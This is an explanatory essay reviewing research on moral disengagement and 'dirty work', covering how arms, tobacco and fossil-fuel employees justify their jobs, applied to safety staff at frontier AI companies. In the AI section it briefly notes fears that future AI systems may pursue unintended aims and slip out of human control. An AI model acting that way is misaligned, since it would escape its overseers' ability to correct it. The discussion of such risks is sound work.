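# How employees of contested industries justify their work, and what this shows about the "better us than them" case for safety-focused AI companies

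## What a contested industry is, and why its employees explain themselves

A contested industry is a legal industry whose products or methods many people consider seriously harmful or wrong. The usual examples are arms manufacture, tobacco, and the extraction of coal, oil and gas. Outsiders ask people in these industries how they can do such work, and psychologists, sociologists and management scholars have spent decades studying how those people cope with doing it. This research now also applies to artificial intelligence companies, where some employees believe that the technology their employer builds could do catastrophic harm. They defend their work by arguing that someone will build the technology anyway and that careful people should be among those who do.

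The outsiders' question does not seem to wear people down. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999), in *How can you do it?*, reasoned that people should find it hard to think well of themselves if society looks down on their occupation, but reported that research "indicates much the opposite". Švagan (2024), in *Bad jobs*, describes a study of cleaners in which almost three quarters were proud of their work, and Litera, in *What do you do for a living?*, lists several more studies in which people in stigmatized jobs report pride. This does not seem to be because they are unaware of the stigma. Ashforth, Kreiner and colleagues, in *Normalizing dirty work*, interviewed managers from 18 such occupations, who were aware of the stigma and had practices for countering it.

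These findings may not hold for people who make missiles or cigarettes, since hardly anybody thinks it wrong to clean an office. Studies of people who hold a job also leave out those who quit because they could no longer bear it. Eyal Press, a journalist with a doctorate in sociology, interviewed some people who had quit for his book *Dirty Work* (2021). The Finnish review *Mitä teettämämme työt* lists the book's main cases as prison psychiatric wards, slaughterhouse lines, military drone operations and oil drilling. According to the New Statesman (2021), many of his interviewees had left their jobs or become whistleblowers because they felt morally compromised. One was a psychologist at a Florida prison where guards had killed a mentally ill inmate by locking him in a scalding shower. She did not report her colleagues because she feared for her safety and needed the work, but she eventually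 quit. Press chose these settings for their moral strain, so his interviewees are not a random sample of workers in contested industries, and neither are the cleaners. Self-respect is common in stigmatized work, but his interviews indicate that some people lose it and leave.

### Contested, illegal, or merely unpleasant

Galvin, Ventresca and Hudson (2004) complained in *Contested Industry Dynamics* that research on legitimacy often confuses how people judge an industry, whether they disagree about it, and whether it is legal. The definition of a contested industry separates these by requiring that the trade be legal and that many people condemn it anyway.

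There is no official list of contested industries, and both the term and the industries it covers vary somewhat between papers. Galvin and colleagues studied tobacco and gambling. *Toward a New Measure of Organizational Legitimacy* also uses the term "contested industries" and tests its method on the global defense industry. In *Legitimacy-seeking organizational strategies in controversial industries*, Reast, Lindgreen and colleagues instead use "controversial" to describe alcohol, gambling and tobacco.

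Because their work is legal, people in contested industries have more ways to justify it than people in criminal trades do, whether or not those justifications are sound. A heroin dealer and a cigarette salesman both sell an addictive product that kills customers, but only the salesman can say that parliament has debated his product, that the treasury taxes it and that adults may lawfully choose to buy it. An arms engineer can go further, since her main customer is often her own elected government.

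Work can be unpleasant without being contested. Sewer maintenance disgusts people, but nobody campaigns to stop it. The sewer worker has to put up with other people's distaste, whereas the cigarette designer faces the charge that the world would be better if her work were not done at all.

Ashforth and Kreiner argue in *Contextualizing Dirty Work* that a "critical mass" of observers is enough to sustain the stereotype of an occupation as tainted, even if others disagree. This threshold is vague, and an industry can be contested in one country or decade and respectable in another.

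### Dirty work and its three taints

The sociologist Everett Hughes, of the University of Chicago, gave scholars the vocabulary for this subject. In his 1951 essay *Work and the Self*, he asked for concepts that would let sociologists compare a junk peddler with a professor without talking down to the peddler or setting out to expose the professor. *How do Clean Workers Cope with Dignity Violations and Idiosyncratic Stigma?* (2019), a conference paper, quotes this request at its start and follows it by studying lecturers at elite British universities who only teach and who feel tainted beside colleagues who do research.

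Hughes's best-known essay on the theme, *Good People and Dirty Work*, is much darker. Hughes (1962) gave it as a public lecture at McGill University shortly after a long visit to West Germany in 1948, and *Social Problems* published it fourteen years later. As Press summarized the argument for Publishers Weekly (2021), every society delegates some unethical activity to a few members, and the rest then disavow it. Hughes's example was Nazi Germany, where the "good people" were the ordinary citizens who did not want to hear about what was going on. He claimed that by tacitly condoning it, they shared in it.

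Press adopted this meaning for his own book. In an interview with the Russell Sage Foundation, he contrasted it with the everyday sense of the phrase, which is physically distasteful work such as hauling garbage. In BloombergQuint's *From Meatpacking to Prisons, Some Americans Are Stuck Doing the Dirtiest Jobs*, he added that profit is too easy an explanation for such work, because it also has what Hughes called an "unconscious mandate" from society. The idea can be applied to an oil company without equating it with the Nazi state. Motorists who deplore oil drilling buy petrol, and voters who dislike the arms trade elect governments that buy arms. An employee who says "you all want this done, you just don't want to do it" is making Hughes's point, though Hughes directed it at the bystanders and did not mean it to excuse the people who did the work.

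Later researchers settled on a broader definition. Dirty work is work that society regards as physically, socially or morally tainted. Ashforth and Kreiner (2015), in *Dirty Work and Dirtier Work*, give an example of each:

- *physical taint*, from contact with dirt, death or danger: garbage collectors;
- *social taint*, from contact with stigmatized people or from a servile role: addiction counsellors;
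- *moral taint*, the stigma of work that people see as sinful, harmful or dishonest: exotic dancers.

Whether work seems tainted depends on who is looking, even when the dirt is real. Ashforth and Kreiner repeat an observation from a hospital where the morgue attendant always took off his bloodstained gown before entering the staff cafeteria, while the surgeons often kept theirs on. This was probably because people associated the attendant's gown with death and the surgeons' gowns with saving lives.

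Occupations gain and lose moral taint even more easily. Actors once bore it because they feigned feelings, shopkeepers because people thought them unscrupulous, and moneylenders because they charged interest. Ashforth and Kreiner connect the general rise of liberal attitudes with a growing acceptance of gambling, prostitution and marijuana businesses in various places. Liberal attitudes also made people care more about human and animal rights, and so less tolerant of child labour and cruelty to livestock. A single event can also taint an occupation, as happened to investment bankers after the recession of 2007–09.

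Moral taint is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing. The people who despised actors were mistaken by almost anyone's present standards, and an arms engineer may reasonably ask whether her critics are mistaken in the same way. But a lack of disapproval would not show that her work is acceptable, since industries that did great harm, such as the cigarette business, have enjoyed long periods of public esteem.

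### Why good salaries do not remove the taint

An occupation can be both prestigious and tainted. Most of the occupations in this literature pay badly, but Ashforth and Kreiner also name defense attorneys and lobbyists as people who do dirty work of high prestige. The taint lowers their standing without cancelling it. In the three industries that matter most here, weapons, tobacco and fossil fuels, the taint comes from what the product does when it works as designed. A missile destroys its target, cigarettes give some smokers cancer, and burning coal, oil or gas warms the climate. Weapons designers and petroleum geologists are well paid, but their degrees and salaries don't change these effects. The moral objection to fossil fuels is also fairly recent. Coal mining has always carried a physical taint because miners come home black with dust, but large numbers of people began to object to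 coal itself only when climate change became widely known.

The taint may be part of the reason pay is high. Schneider, Brun and Weber, in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, combined surveys, laboratory experiments and administrative data, and found that work people perceive as immoral pays more. They name tobacco and weapons as fields that a "widespread impression" holds to be inherently immoral. The experiments matter because the premium in wage records alone might reflect something else about the firms. Schneider and colleagues also found that people more willing to act immorally mind such jobs less, and in the laboratory took them more often. If this sorting carries over to real careers, it would explain part of the puzzle about self-respect. Some employees of contested industries would feel little shame because the people who would have felt it applied elsewhere. This cannot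 be the whole explanation, because many of Press's interviewees took the job first and suffered afterwards.

The stigma of a contested industry also reaches employees whose own occupations carry none. For *Dirty work as seriality*, Jensen and Sandström (2016) chose ten such people, five from a Swedish arms company and five from two Swedish pornography companies, and interviewed each of them twice, about three to six months apart. They included an IT systems administrator, an assembler, a market communicator and several people who did bookkeeping and sales support. All had to be ready, at work and away from it, to deal with what others thought of their employer. They also had to do this alone, without the kind of occupational culture that garbage collectors or exotic dancers can draw on for jokes and replies to critics. Jensen and Sandström compare them to the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre's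 example of people waiting for the same bus, who share a situation without forming a group. Ten interviewees are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that having an ordinary job at a contested company does not always protect someone from having to answer for their employer.

Moral taint seems to be the hardest of the three to live with. Jensen and Sandström quote Ashforth and Kreiner's formula that physical and social dirt are "more necessary than evil" and moral dirt "more evil than necessary". A garbage collector can tell critics that someone has to collect the garbage, but critics of a contested industry dispute that its work is necessary, so its employees have to argue that it is. Employees with professional qualifications face more pressure to explain themselves. Someone on a slaughterhouse line can often say truthfully that there was no other work in town, but outsiders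 assume that an engineer could have worked elsewhere, and they want to know why she didn't.

### AI companies and their safety staff

A frontier AI company develops the most capable general AI models, which can handle a wide range of tasks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are examples. Safety staff are employees whose stated task is to reduce the risks of their company's systems, for instance by testing models for dangerous abilities or looking for ways to make them behave as intended. Some of them call their employer's product dangerous. They fear that people will use capable models to make weapons or attack computer networks, and that future systems may come to pursue aims nobody intended and slip out of human control. In May 2023 the heads of all three companies also signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organization, which placed the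 risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The gravest accusations against older contested industries have mostly come from outside, but some employees of frontier AI companies make such accusations themselves, so they have to justify their work to their own consciences as well as to strangers.

### Belief, truth and sufficiency

Two bodies of research deal with such explanations. Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, studied how people act against their own moral standards without self-censure. He described eight mechanisms that make this possible and called the process *moral disengagement*. Research on dirty work examines how people keep their self-esteem when others disapprove of their work. Ashforth and Kreiner argue that the stigma itself fosters a strong group culture in which the work takes on a better meaning.

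Bandura's account applies only when someone breaks a standard she holds. An engineer who has thought about it and sincerely sees nothing wrong in building missiles has no self-censure to switch off, but her neighbours may still avoid her because of her work. Dirty-work researchers can describe her situation without deciding whether building missiles is wrong.

Critics of contested industries often accuse employees of *rationalization*, which means giving reasons for a conclusion that one reached or kept for other motives. A rationalization can look exactly like an honest argument from the outside, because the difference is whether the person's view depends on the reasons given. An engineer is rationalizing if, on learning that her reasons were false, she would find new ones rather than drop her view, because she really holds it for the sake of her mortgage or the pleasure of a hard technical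 problem.

Suppose an employee of a missile manufacturer says that her missiles prevent wars by deterring attack. The first question is why she believes this, and the answer will involve her training, her salary and her colleagues. The second is whether it is true, which scholars of war and diplomacy can study without knowing anything about her. The third is whether it is enough to justify her work. Even if the missiles do deter attack, it may still be wrong to build them for a government that fires them at civilians, or to threaten whole cities for the sake of peace.

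People on both sides treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. A critic notices that the engineer's belief is convenient and concludes that it must be false, although convenient beliefs are sometimes true. The engineer shows that her claim is true and concludes that she is excused, although a true claim may be too weak to justify what she does. Research on moral disengagement and dirty work can help explain why people believe their justifications, but it can't show whether missiles deter, or how much they would have to deter for the work to be right.

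## How moral disengagement works and how it is measured

People with the same moral standards can behave very differently. Bandura (1999), in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities*, explained this by how people regulate their own conduct. As they grow up, they adopt standards from those around them. They then watch their own conduct, compare it with these standards, and approve of or condemn themselves. Bandura called these reactions self-sanctions. People mostly avoid doing what they expect to condemn themselves for, and Bandura thought that moral reasoning affects behaviour through these self-sanctions.

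Suppose a missile engineer believes that she must not help to kill civilians, and her company wins an order from a government that bombs towns. If she expects to despise herself for working on it, she will probably ask for a transfer. But self-sanctions like this operate only when something activates them, and she can prevent that in four ways. She can come to see the work itself as good, play down her own part in it, ignore or dispute its effects, or think less of the people it kills. Her standard stays the same throughout, and she may still apply it strictly in the rest of her life.

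### The eight mechanisms

Bandura placed eight mechanisms at these four points. The remarks in the last column are made-up examples.

| Point | Mechanism | How it works | What an employee might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conduct | Moral justification | presenting harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose | "Our missiles keep the peace." |
| The conduct | Euphemistic labelling | giving harmful conduct a harmless or technical name | "I'm in nicotine delivery." |
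| The conduct | Advantageous comparison | making conduct look acceptable by setting it beside something worse | "Gas is a lot cleaner than coal." |
| One's own agency | Displacement of responsibility | assigning responsibility for one's conduct to an authority, a customer or circumstances | "The government licensed the export. I didn't." |
| One's own agency | Diffusion of responsibility | spreading responsibility over so many people or steps that nobody feels it | "I wrote a few thousand lines of the guidance code." |
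| The consequences | Disregard or distortion of consequences | ignoring, minimizing or disputing the harm | "Nobody can show that our oil caused that flood." |
| The victims | Dehumanization | seeing the people harmed as less than fully human | "Those people only understand force." |
| The victims | Attribution of blame | holding the victims responsible for what happens to them | "It says on the packet that smoking kills." |

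Bandura thought the three mechanisms that change how people see their conduct were the most powerful when combined, because they replace self-censure with self-approval. An engineer who believes that her missiles keep the peace can be proud of her job and try to get better at it, rather than just put up with it.

Displacing responsibility need not make employees careless. Bandura distinguished their duty to their superiors from their accountability for the effects of their actions. Someone who felt neither would work only when supervised. The employees most useful to a harmful enterprise take their duty very seriously but feel no accountability for the results. They resemble conscientious professionals more than people who merely follow orders. Division of labour makes it easier to feel this way, because people whose task has become routine focus on doing it efficiently and stop asking what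 it is for.

The boundaries between the mechanisms are unclear. Bandura discussed the excuse that circumstances forced someone to act under attribution of blame, but he and his colleagues had earlier written a questionnaire item about bad living conditions to measure displacement of responsibility. None of the mechanisms specifically covers the claim that someone else would do the work anyway. It could count as displacement of responsibility, or as distortion of consequences if the speaker means that her work makes no difference to the harm.

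Moral disengagement usually develops gradually. Bandura describes a prison guard who strapped convicts' legs to the chair at 126 gas executions. At first he would think about it after he got home, but in the end, he said, "it was just another job". Bandura also describes Frank Terpil, a former CIA man who sold weapons and assassination equipment to dictators and deliberately avoided finding out what they did with them. People in a legal industry are not much like Terpil, but Bandura used him to show that such a trader depends on many respectable businesses whose staff also have to avoid thinking about where the goods are going.

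### Looking for the mechanisms in company papers

White, Bandura and Bero (2009), in *Moral disengagement in the corporate world*, looked for these mechanisms in four industries whose products or production methods damage health: tobacco, lead, vinyl chloride (the gas used to make PVC plastic) and the industries whose dust causes silicosis, a lung disease. They coded internal documents and public statements connected with the industries' research for modes of moral disengagement, and found all but one of the modes in every industry. They also slightly widened the last group of mechanisms. In Bandura's account people disparage and blame their victims, but these industries did the same to their critics. This makes sense in a dispute about research, where a critic may be the scientist who discovered the harm.

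So the language of moral disengagement is common in the papers of harmful industries, but it is much harder to tell what the writers were thinking. A press officer who denies that cigarettes cause cancer may know that they do, in which case she is lying to the public and may still feel that it is wrong. Internal documents are better evidence because they were not written for outsiders, but a manager writing to other managers is also trying to persuade someone. Most employees of a lead company never wrote anything that ended up in an archive.

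The choice of material also limits the result. Historians had collected the lead, vinyl chloride and silica papers for their own research, so they are not a random sample of what the companies wrote. All four industries were harmful, so the coding cannot show how often the same language occurs in harmless ones. A hospital's papers, for example, would also contain many references to worthy purposes and technical names for unpleasant procedures.

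Because it is hard to know what employees think, some research can study the organization instead. Fida (2024), in *The suspension of morality in organisations*, argues that research on individuals' moral disengagement misses a social and organizational component, and points to scandals such as the American opioid epidemic, which led to settlements of 26 billion dollars. On this view, a company's approved phrases are worth studying even if nobody can tell which employees believe them, though studying them wouldn't show how any particular employee comes to terms with her work.

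### Questionnaires and what they predict

Before the 1990s, the evidence for the theory came mostly from history and laboratory experiments. In a 1975 experiment by Bandura and two colleagues, participants chose the strength of electric shocks for people who had solved problems badly. (The apparatus delivered no shocks.) They chose stronger shocks when they decided as a group, and when they had heard the recipients described in animal terms. Experiments like this show that the conditions the theory describes make people harsher. But Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues admitted in *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (1996) that researchers had only presumed that self-excusing thoughts produced the effect, because nobody had a way to measure those thoughts.

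Bandura and colleagues wrote a questionnaire of 32 statements, four for each of the eight mechanisms, and gave it to 799 schoolchildren aged 10 to 15 near Rome. The children marked how far they agreed on a three-point scale. *Moral Disengagement*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, lists some of the statements, including one for advantageous comparison that it is okay to insult a classmate because beating him or her is worse. The answers did not fall into eight separate groups, so the researchers added them up into a single score.

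They then compared the scores with ratings of how often each child hit or insulted others. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they rise together exactly. Among the younger children, the correlation was 0.52 for self-ratings, 0.46 for classmates' ratings, 0.38 for parents' and 0.22 for teachers'. Among the older ones, it was 0.36 for self-ratings, 0.29 for both classmates' and parents' ratings, and only 0.06 for teachers'. The correlations for self-ratings are probably too high, since a child who is willing to admit to one bad thing may also be willing to admit to another, but the classmates' ratings do not have this problem.

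The mechanisms also differed in how strongly they correlated with delinquent behaviour such as stealing and truancy. The correlation was 0.42 for mechanisms that change how people see the conduct, 0.39 for those that change how they see the victims, 0.21 for disputing the consequences and 0.19 for obscuring one's responsibility. This ranking may not hold for adults at work, because employees of large companies can obscure their responsibility by pointing to export licences and chains of command, which schoolchildren don't have.

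Moore, Detert and colleagues (2012), in *Why Employees Do Bad Things*, built a scale for adults. They tried out 74 statements on 454 people in full-time jobs and, after a further round of testing, kept eight, one for each mechanism. The statements concern general misdeeds such as lying, cheating and stealing, so that anyone can answer them. Moore and colleagues then tested the scale on four more groups:

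- **272 American undergraduates** filled it in, and about 240 of them reported a month later how often they had done any of 13 things such as taking cheap items from a shop. The correlation was 0.31.
- **304 MBA students** imagined themselves as junior traders whose boss tells them to fax misleading information to a client. Eighteen per cent said they would send it. Each additional point on the seven-point scale roughly doubled the odds of this answer (an odds ratio of 2.15).
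- **250 undergraduates** faced a choice between their own interest and treating subordinates fairly at work. Here the odds ratio for the selfish choice was 1.93.
- **141 employees** in the southern United States were the only group in which other people reported on real behaviour at work. Higher scores went with more unethical behaviour in the reports of supervisors and of coworkers.

A correlation of 0.31 means that the scores account for about a tenth of the differences in reported misconduct. When Moore and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, such as empathy and a readiness to manipulate people, the scale explained a further three percentage points of those differences. That is a respectable result for eight statements, but it also means that plenty of people with high scores behave well. Other researchers have linked moral disengagement to many kinds of misconduct at work.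 Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) reviewed this research in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of the Antecedents, Theoretical Correlates, and Consequences*, which also covers task performance, the wish to quit, and helpful acts that go beyond the job.

All of this is indirect evidence about contested industries. Misconduct in these studies means acts such as fraud, theft and lying, which break company rules or the law. A missile engineer who does her job well breaks neither. Her critics object to the work she is told to do, so a scale that predicts who will send a fraudulent fax may be of little use in predicting who will take a job with an arms company.

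### A process or a trait

Moore and colleagues treat moral disengagement as a trait, a general readiness to accept excuses that is stronger in some people than in others. Bandura had described it as a process in which a person reinterprets one kind of act and may stay strict about everything else. Critics in business ethics complain that researchers use the same term for both and then mix up the findings. The critics counted 16 of 56 studies in the field as ambiguous in this way.

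If moral disengagement is a trait, a contested industry may attract people who already have flexible consciences, as the laboratory findings of Schneider and colleagues on who accepts immoral work suggest. If it is a process, a scrupulous person can take the job and gradually change how she sees the work. A petroleum geologist who would never pad her expenses might score very low on the workplace scale and still avoid every article about climate change.

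Those who use the scales can reply that a trait and a process are compatible, because some people may go through the process more readily than others. Bandura and colleagues wrote of "proneness" to moral disengagement in 1996, although Bandura later objected strongly to treating it as a character trait. Circumstances also matter. The lecture notes describe a comparison of Americans before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which found a significant rise in moral disengagement and a rise in support for military force. A fixed trait would not have changed so quickly. *Moral disengagement in youth*, by Luo and Bussey, likewise describes a process that personal and environmental factors may increase or suppress.

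This reply is good enough for predicting misconduct across many workplaces, which was Moore and colleagues' aim, but it does not show whether a particular engineer is disengaging from her standards about missiles. For that, a researcher would have to ask her about missiles, preferably both before she took the job and some years into it.

### Before the act or after it

In 1957 the American sociologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described how juvenile delinquents excuse themselves, for instance by saying that nobody really got hurt. They called these excuses techniques of neutralization and argued that delinquents often have them ready beforehand, which makes the offence possible. Bandura agreed, writing that people do not ordinarily do harm until they have justified it to themselves. A sceptic would say that people do what they want and think of the excuse later.

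The questionnaire studies are weaker evidence on this point than they look. Bandura and colleagues collected their data from the children at a single stage. Rival models in which an aggressive temperament came first and moral disengagement followed fitted the data poorly, but the researchers still advised caution about cause and effect. Moore and colleagues surveyed undergraduates twice, a month apart, but they asked how often the students had done these things, so some of the shoplifting may well have happened before the first survey. The evidence from the MBA students is clearer because they filled in the scale before they decided about the fax, although no real client stood to lose money.

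Later work allows for moral disengagement both before and after the act. According to *On the Effects of Ethical Climate(s) on Employees’ Behavior*, it can work automatically and in advance, so that people never notice a moral problem, or it can be a rationalization after the fact. *A Multi-Functional View of Moral Disengagement* models what people do after they act and learn the consequences. *Withstanding moral disengagement* examines how bad behaviour at work becomes routine, and includes a path in which the behaviour leads to disengagement over time. Ogunfowora, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Do moral disengagers experience guilt following workplace misconduct?*, report that people who disengage easily also expect to feel less guilt, though the guilt they later feel may differ from what they expect.

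Defenders of Bandura's order have a good reply here, because a job, unlike a theft, goes on for years. An engineer who finds an excuse on Friday for that week's work will already have it when she starts work again on Monday. Even if the excuse played no part in her decision to join the company, it may help explain why she is still there.

### Agreeing with something that is true

These scales measure whether someone agrees with a justification. A child in the Italian study got a higher score for agreeing that children who live in bad conditions cannot be blamed for behaving aggressively. Philosophers and criminologists have long argued about this, and a thoughtful twelve-year-old may have agreed with some of them. Another item said that it is all right to lie to keep your friends out of trouble, but whether it is all right surely depends on the kind of trouble. The score also doesn't measure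 whether the child thinks hitting people is wrong in the first place.

This may not matter much for bullying and theft. Nearly everyone thinks they are wrong, so a child who accepts every excuse for them is probably revealing something about himself. But people disagree about whether a contested industry's work is wrong. Burning gas releases less carbon dioxide than burning coal for the same amount of energy. A gas company employee who agrees with that statement would get the same score for advantageous comparison as a colleague who agreed with a false one, and neither score would show whether the comparison justifies drilling for more gas.

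Bandura's example of moral courage shows that the form of a justification is a poor guide to whether it is sound. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers massacred 500 Vietnamese women, children and old men. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, put his aircraft in the line of fire and ordered his gunner to shoot at the approaching Americans if they tried to harm the remaining villagers. Thompson could justify threatening to kill his own countrymen by pointing to a worthy purpose, and an officer might defend an atrocity the same way. Thompson's justification was sound because the villagers really were about to die and his threat was a way to save them.

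## How stigmatized occupations build a positive identity

Ashforth and Kreiner's 1999 theory is about how people cope with others' contempt for their work, whether or not the work breaks their own standards. They focused on *identity work*, what people say and do to form and defend a view of who they are, and thought that people in stigmatized occupations do much of their identity work together.

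In their theory, stigma usually attaches to an occupation rather than to the personal qualities of the people in it. It therefore threatens them as a group, and they respond by developing a strong culture. The culture includes an ideology, a shared set of ideas about what the work is for and how to judge it, which gives the work a better meaning. The culture also affects whose views they take seriously and whom they compare themselves with, which weakens the effect of any remaining disapproval.

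### Reframing, recalibrating and refocusing

Ashforth and Kreiner identify three tactics in the ideology. *Reframing* gives the job a positive meaning, as when dogcatchers say they prevent bites and rabies (an example from HR Salon's *Somebody Has to Do It*, an article about Ashforth's later research). *Recalibrating* changes the standard by which people judge the taint. An undertaker might say that squeamishness about corpses is out of date. *Refocusing* moves attention to the untainted parts of the job, as when a manure spreader talks about his autonomy and how much he enjoys being outdoors.

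Some ideologies persuade outsiders more easily than others. In *Contextualizing Dirty Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner list masculinity, critical service, heroism, achievement and financial reward among the themes that occupations use. They repeat an argument that American firefighters have a better reputation than prison officers because people associate fighting fires with masculine heroism and guarding prisoners with caregiving, although both jobs seem about equally dirty. If that is right, an ideology works best when it draws on something the public already admires. A cigarette designer has no justification that the public admires as much as an arms engineer's appeal to national defence.

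An engineer who designs missile guidance systems reframes her work if she says that an accurate missile spares people near the target. She recalibrates if she judges an arms sale by whether it is legal and stops asking who will die. She refocuses if she thinks and talks mostly about the mathematics, which is hard and interesting and would be much the same for a weather satellite.

Employees of the Swedish arms company that Jensen and Sandström studied made remarks of all these kinds. Some stressed that the company defends people and borders rather than attacking them. A senior communicator called the industry an important generator of new technology in Sweden. A senior market manager said that following the government's export rules guaranteed that the company did nothing wrong, "not just legally but also morally". Law enforcement staff argue in a similar way. *How Do Social Workers Cope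 with Hopeless Missions and Dirty Work?* describes how they emphasize the legal side of their work to counter its taint, and treats this as reframing. The appeal to law could equally count as recalibrating, since it replaces a moral test with a legal one. The three tactics overlap, and how a researcher labels a particular remark probably doesn't matter much.

### Choosing whose opinion counts

The missile engineer still knows that some people despise her job. She can protect herself by condemning her critics as naive, or as hypocrites who live safely behind an army that somebody has to equip. She can also give more weight to the views of people who respect the work, such as her colleagues, the officers who test the system and perhaps a father who served. And she can choose to compare herself with people who make her look careful or scrupulous, such as a landmine maker or an arms dealer who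 sells to anyone. Imperial College London gives a milder example from finance, in which an adviser on bank loans compares himself with a payday lender.

Condemning critics was one of the five techniques that Sykes and Matza found among juvenile delinquents. According to *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, the other four were denying responsibility, denying the injury, denying that there is a victim, and appealing to higher loyalties. Criminologists described condemning critics as an aid to delinquency, but it also appears in the literature on dirty work as a way for people in legal jobs to protect their self-esteem.

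There is some evidence that discounting critics makes employees more satisfied with their jobs. A press column, *Why employees want to work in vilified industries*, reports a study in which Thomas Roulet found that job satisfaction increased at firms facing disapproval, provided that employees regarded the criticism as illegitimate. Whether employees think the critics have a point may therefore matter more than how many critics there are. But the causation could also run the other way, since people who already like their jobs have a reason to find fault with the critics.

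### What managers teach

The 1999 theory explains little about how newcomers learn all this, which Ashforth and colleagues investigated in their 2007 study of managers. According to HR Salon, 39 of the 54 managers they interviewed said society misunderstood their occupation. Managers help new workers make sense of their work and teach them how to deal with outsiders, so a way of thinking that one employee invented can become normal for the whole group. One manager of animal control officers said he told all of them "you have to find something you really, really like about this job".

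The managers' practices fell into four types. Three of them were occupational ideologies, social buffers (people whose company protects a worker from disapproval), and confronting clients and the public. A chauffeur might refuse to let a client treat him as a servant, a lawyer might joke about being an ambulance chaser, and a car salesman might go out of his way to be honest. The salesman's tactic is unusual because it changes how he does his job as well as how he talks about it.

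The fourth type consisted of defensive tactics. Bouwmeester and Kok (2018), in *Moral or Dirty Leadership*, list seven of them:

- avoiding any mention of the tainted part;
- gallows humour;
- accepting the stigma and expecting less;
- comparing the job with worse jobs or worse times;
- condemning the critics;
- blaming clients or keeping a distance from them;
- separating oneself from one's role at work.

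The missile engineer could use any of these, and people at the Swedish arms company used several. A market communicator sometimes gave strangers only the acronym of the parent company, which they didn't recognize but were too embarrassed to ask about. When a stranger on a flight found out, she offered him her business card in case he needed any cannons. An assembler said what mattered was how the customer used the product. An IT administrator told his children they didn't need to talk about where he worked, because they couldn't argue about it as easily as he could.

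Managers are useful sources because they have trained many newcomers. But they have also stayed in the occupation long enough to be promoted, and part of their job is helping staff feel good about the work.

Employers may also shape the ideology for their own purposes. *Constrained Morality in the Work of Corporate Lawyers* draws on interviews with 58 practitioners in Singapore's commercial legal industry. It concludes that a managerial and economic focus limits the expression of morality at work to commercial and instrumental ends, and subordinates it to the interests of lucrative clients and the firm. Ashforth and Kreiner (1999) described stigmatized groups building a culture to defend themselves, whereas the lawyers' narrow idea of morality came from the commercial focus of their work. A missile company likewise has good reasons of its own for wanting its engineers to believe that accuracy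 saves lives.

### Mixed feelings

People in stigmatized work report more than pride, and Kreiner, Ashforth and Sluss (2006) revised the theory to account for this in *Identity dynamics in occupational dirty work*. They combined two theories that psychologists usually treat as competing. According to social identity theory, people want to think well of the groups they belong to. According to system justification theory, people tend to regard the existing social order as fair, even when it ranks them low. Someone with a stigmatized job can therefore want to defend it and also share society's low opinion of it.

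They also argued that most work carries some stigma. Ashforth and Kreiner had already included prestigious occupations in 1999 by dividing each of the three taints into high-prestige and low-prestige forms. The missile engineer's job is an example of high-prestige moral taint. The 2006 paper added the question of how much of the job the stigma covers. Doctors handle bodily fluids, for example, but few people think of medicine as a dirty job. *Social Identity and Extreme Work*, a 2013 conference paper, summarizes the resulting predictions. People with a stigma on only some parts of their work are more likely to *disidentify*, or define themselves as separate from their occupation. Those with a pervasive stigma, such as embalmers and prison guards, are more likely to be ambivalent.

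A prison guard might tell his children to find a better job than his and, the same evening, defend the prison service to a neighbour who criticized it. For the missile engineer, how far the stigma reaches depends on how she describes her occupation. If she calls herself a weapons designer, it covers nearly everything she does, but if she calls herself an engineer who happens to work on missiles, it covers only part of what she is, and she can keep her distance from the arms trade.

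### Why moral taint is harder to counter

Garbage collectors have what Bouwmeester and Kok call a "necessity shield", which people in morally tainted work mostly lack. In *Dirty Work and Dirtier Work*, Ashforth and Kreiner predicted that people without this shield would feel more strongly that they were a distinct group, rely more on one another for support, condemn their critics more, and leave more of the job of defending their work to the organization.

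These were propositions for others to test, and the results are mixed. Bouwmeester and Kok report that Vaast and Levina's study of retail bankers found heavy use of comparison, though the most common tactic was blaming other groups. The study did not find bankers using each other as social buffers, perhaps because their status was high enough that they didn't need to. A study of sex shop workers did find them using each other in this way.

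The Swedish arms employees do not fit the prediction well. The senior communicator said that in all his years there nobody had discussed working in the arms industry. None of the interviewees had been trained to answer critics, and the assembler did not see why his union should raise the subject. The market communicator had picked up her arguments by noticing how colleagues justified where they worked, without discussing it with them. But she suspected that product developers might talk about it more. None of the interviewees designed weapons, so the study cannot show whether a team of guidance engineers has the strong culture that the theory requires.

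### The two theories side by side

Many of these tactics resemble Bandura's mechanisms, but the match is incomplete.

| Dirty-work tactic | Nearest mechanism of moral disengagement | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Reframing | Moral justification | Reframed work need not harm anyone |
| Recalibrating | None | Bandura assumes that the person's standards stay the same |
| Refocusing | Disregard of consequences | The person may be ignoring dirt or low status rather than harm |
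| Comparing oneself with selected others | Advantageous comparison | People compare occupations, where Bandura has them compare acts |
| Blaming clients | Displacement of responsibility | Very little |
| Condemning critics | None of the original eight | Bandura and his co-authors added it when they studied company papers |
| Giving weight to supporters | None | It protects against other people's contempt rather than one's own |

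Two of Bandura's mechanisms, dehumanization and attribution of blame, concern victims. Dirty-work researchers have no general counterpart for them, because some dirty work, such as garbage collection, has no victims. The closest tactic is blaming clients, which is similar only when the client is also the person harmed, as smokers are in the tobacco industry.

When the missile engineer says that accuracy saves lives, she may be answering her neighbours, her own conscience, or both. One way to find out is to ask whether she still needs the argument among people who don't know what she does. If she goes over it even when she is alone, she is probably not worried mainly about her neighbours' contempt.

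### When the stigma is deserved

Researchers on dirty work mostly treat the stigma as a misfortune. Imperial College London's article attributes it to a conditioned bias against people in "immoral" professions (the quotation marks are the article's) and predicts wider benefits from lifting it. University of Cincinnati's *Job stigma bringing you down?* (2025) advises workers to "shake it off" and presents research on how self-confidence and supportive managers affect job performance. This is good advice for a garbage collector, because his work is useful and the contempt for it is unfair. Everyone gains if he feels better and does his job better.

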